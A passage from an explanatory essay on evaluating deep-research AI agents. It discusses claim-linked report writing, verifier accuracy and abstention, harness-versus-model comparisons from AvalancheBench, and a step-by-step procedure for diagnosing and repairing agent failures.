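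ClaimProbe splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, the condition of citations, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Wu found that strong research systems can omit important evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stay the same. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), which tests reports based on text and images, found a similar gap. Many models scored fairly well on the report as a whole but much lower on citations, supported claims, and the final answer.

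ClaimWriter replaces the usual step in which a model reads its notes and writes the report. It works in three stages:

1. It extracts individual facts from the sources.
2. It assigns them to an outline based on the user's request.
3. It drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources.

For the Maren Island report, one extracted fact might be that the *Halcyon* carried 412,000 passengers in 2012, with a link to the statistics office's table. The outline would place it under passenger numbers. The model writing that section would see the claim and its source together, so it would be less likely to cite the newspaper's forecast by mistake.

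Wu put ClaimWriter into three existing research frameworks and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. The overall quality of the reports stayed largely the same.

A report writer could reduce hallucination simply by saying less, but it would then probably include fewer of the necessary facts. Recall instead rose by factors of 1.2 to 1.7. Since recall can't exceed 100%, the original writers' recall was at most 83% where it rose by a factor of 1.2, and at most 59% where it rose by a factor of 1.7. They therefore left out at least 17% to 41% of the necessary facts that ClaimProbe looked for. Qwen3.8 Max lost only about 10% of its breadth score between retrieval and report, so the room for improvement seems to vary a great deal between systems and measures.

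The number of errors that remain depends on the starting rate as well as these factors. If 20 of every 100 claims were hallucinated before the change, between four and eight would remain after it. The audit may also favor the writer, because ClaimProbe checks claims against sources and ClaimWriter builds reports from claims linked to sources. A test by other researchers with a different audit would show how much of the gain comes from this similarity. I would still expect a substantial part of the gain to remain in such a test, because users need better links between claims and sources regardless of who measures them.

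Failure counts can show improvements that an overall quality score does not reflect. With ClaimWriter, reports became much more faithful to their sources, but their quality scores stayed stable. A team that watched only the overall score would have seen almost no reason to adopt it.

ClaimWriter also makes reports easier to update. If the statistics office revises its figure for 2012, the system can find the claims linked to that figure and rewrite only the passages that use them. Wu reports that ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods, and at lower cost. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds deep research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns, a weakness this approach addresses.

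A faithful writer can't correct what the search missed, and it will repeat a false source like those in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* Separating the writer from the searcher is also not enough to explain Wu's results. *SearchArt* (2026) also splits research into planning and writing phases, mainly to keep old results from filling the context. ClaimWriter differs in that it keeps a link between each claim and its source.

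### Verification and abstention

A separate verifier checks claims after the agent has written them. *DeepFact* reports 83.4% accuracy for its verifier on claims from research reports. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the verifier is equally accurate on true and false claims. It will catch about eight of the false claims and wrongly flag about 15 of the true ones. If the agent deletes everything the verifier flags, the report will lose more true claims than false ones. The agent would do better to check each flagged claim against its source and delete only the ones it can't support.

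People also make mistakes when they check claims. In *DeepFact*'s controlled study, unassisted PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after rounds of auditing. A team that tests a verifier against one person's quick labels may therefore be measuring that person's mistakes.

To abstain, an agent needs an alternative to guessing. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) provides one in the agent's instructions. When evidence is missing, the agent must either re-examine the candidate evidence or state in the report that the evidence is insufficient and how this affects the conclusions. It must also record conflicts between sources. These rules are reasonable, but including them in a prompt does not show that they improve results. The experiment in *Search Engines Never Say No* is more informative because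 it measured how much explicit refusals from the search tool reduced hallucinated answers.

An agent often doesn't need to refuse the whole question. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose that a legal assistant should answer, narrow its answer, ask a question, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain, depending on what the legal authorities support. Anyone evaluating such a change has to give credit for narrowed answers and justified abstentions, or a successful change will look useless.

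### Changing the model or the harness

To find out which failures design can remove, researchers have to vary the harness and the model separately. Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AvalancheBench*, which gives an agent 58 business questions about three fictional companies. The companies' data include customer reviews, advertising images and support documents. The researchers generated the data from a written specification, so they know which facts the agent should recover. The agent can use "semantic operators", database commands that have a language model read text or images.

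Each cell shows the share of available points, averaged over three runs.

| Harness and model | E-commerce | Travel | Customer support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.973 | 0.696 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.947 | 0.585 | 0.856 | 0.796 |
| CoCo, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.840 | 0.552 | 0.853 | 0.748 |
| CoCo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.818 | 0.481 | 0.861 | 0.720 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.836 | 0.422 | 0.755 | 0.671 |

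The harness made the largest difference on the travel task, where Opus 4.8 scored 0.130 higher in CoCo than in Claude Code. With only three runs each, this gap is less than twice its standard error. Within CoCo, replacing Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the travel score by 0.215, almost five times its standard error, so the model seems to matter more than the harness on this task. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Sonnet 5 on customer support in the same harness. CoCo belongs to Snowflake, where most of the researchers work. The scores come from three LLM judges that the researchers have not yet tested against independent human grading.

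Kłeczek and colleagues then traced every lost point in four of the configurations to the earliest stage that went wrong.

| Cause | Share of lost points |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudged what the question required | 51.5% |
| It used a shortcut, such as keyword matching, where it needed to interpret the content | 22.8% |
| It used a semantic operator incorrectly | 13.5% |
| It missed or misread the content itself | 6.3% |
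| The semantic operator returned a wrong result | 2.5% |
| It made a mistake with structured data, such as a wrong filter | 1.8% |
| It drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts | 1.7% |

A better database engine could recover only a few of these points directly. The leading cause on each task was the same in all four configurations, although they used two models and three harnesses. Stronger configurations made fewer mistakes, but mostly of the same kind. The experiment did not test a repair aimed at any one cause, so better design might still remove these mistakes.

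A checklist of constraints is the obvious fix for misjudged requirements. One question asked the agent to compare sales in the peak months of a product defect with the same months a year later. In one run, CoCo with GPT-5.6 Sol identified the peak as June to September but then compared April to September. It used the correct months in its other two runs, so it could follow the instruction but did so inconsistently. Checking the answer against the question might have caught the error. Kłeczek and colleagues recommend such checks but did not test them, so the 51.5% is an upper limit on the possible gain, not an estimate of it.

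Failures can also spread from one question to later ones. Wrong results carried over from earlier questions account for 28.5% of the lost points, and the original errors account for 13.3%. On average, each original error caused failures on about two later questions, so preventing it could recover up to three times the points lost on the question where it occurred.

On the travel task in CoCo, GPT-5.6 Sol described each image before forming groups, and none of its mistakes led to further errors. In Codex, it sorted the images into a fixed list of labels, and mistakes on the grouping question led to further errors in two of three runs. It lost more of the available points to isolated mistakes in CoCo (30%, against 23% in Codex), but fewer points in total (30% against 41%). A developer could build the step of describing each image first into either harness. It also seems sensible to add checks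 on results that many later answers depend on, even if other errors are more common.

### Will stronger models make scaffolding unnecessary?

Scaffolding is everything in a harness that guides the model, such as planners, checklists and verifiers. One can argue that a team should wait for the next model instead of building more scaffolding, because some failures have disappeared with newer models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on one-hop questions, which take a single step, about long texts. In one of two settings, GPT-4o answered between 69% and 88% correctly, depending on the length of the text. GPT-5 answered all of them correctly in both settings at every length, so a component built to help GPT-4o find a passage could not have raised GPT-5's score in these tests.

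Scaffolding can even limit a stronger model. A fixed plan may prevent it from using a better one, and every hand-off can lose information. Kim and colleagues found that multi-agent gains turn negative as the baseline improves, which is consistent with this argument. The gap of 0.215 between two models in the same harness is also consistent with it.

The counterargument is that better harnesses still help capable models. *Caesar* (2026) describes a system that explores the web using a graph and then challenges its own draft answers. With the small model GPT-5-mini handling exploration, Caesar scored 26.16 at an estimated $5 per task. Gemini 3's research tool scored 24.37 at about the same cost, and the tools based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 21.00 and 16.16. The tasks asked for creative answers, so the result may not carry over to factual research, and the commercial tools differ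 from Caesar in more than their harnesses. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the model alone determines performance.

Whether a part of the scaffolding stays useful as models improve depends on what it does. A prompt that reminds the model to read the whole question may become useless with the next release. Links from claims to their sources will remain useful because users need a way to check even a very good model. Access to closed sites and a saved record of what the agent read will also remain useful. A practical way to find out which parts are still needed is to remove each one when the model changes and measure whether anything gets worse.

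### A procedure for a team

A team can estimate the missing quantities in the formula before it builds anything expensive.

1. **Sample traces.** Draw runs at random from the questions that users actually ask, including runs that succeeded. Keep a second set of questions aside for the final comparison.
2. **Label the failures.** Have two people label the same runs independently, after checking that the reference answers are right. Allow more than one label per run, and allow "undetermined". Record the decisive error where the trace reveals it.
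3. **Intervene by hand.** Take about 30 failed runs from each large category and correct the suspected error, for example by supplying a better query or the right passage. The correction should contain only what the agent could have known at that step.
4. **Rerun the agent.** Continue each run several times from the corrected step and several times from the original one. The difference estimates how often a perfect repair of that error would lead to success.
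5. **Build the most promising repair and compare.** Run the old and new agents on the questions set aside, with the same model, sources and budget. Count the answers that the repair fixes and those it breaks, along with justified abstentions and cost.

The estimates from step 4 will be rough. If 15 of 30 hand-corrected runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. That is still precise enough to rule out a repair that could hardly help even if it always worked. A real repair will do worse than a correction by hand, because it first has to recognize the error.

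The final comparison needs more questions than teams may expect. In the worked example, the stopping check was tested on 1,000 questions, where it fixed 30 answers and broke six. The net gain of 24 has a standard error of about six, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On 100 questions, the same check would fix about three answers and break one or none, which could easily happen by chance. Running the old agent twice on the same questions shows how many answers change without any repair.

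If the new agent is better, the team should label a new sample of its failures before choosing what to fix next, because the old counts come from the previous agent.
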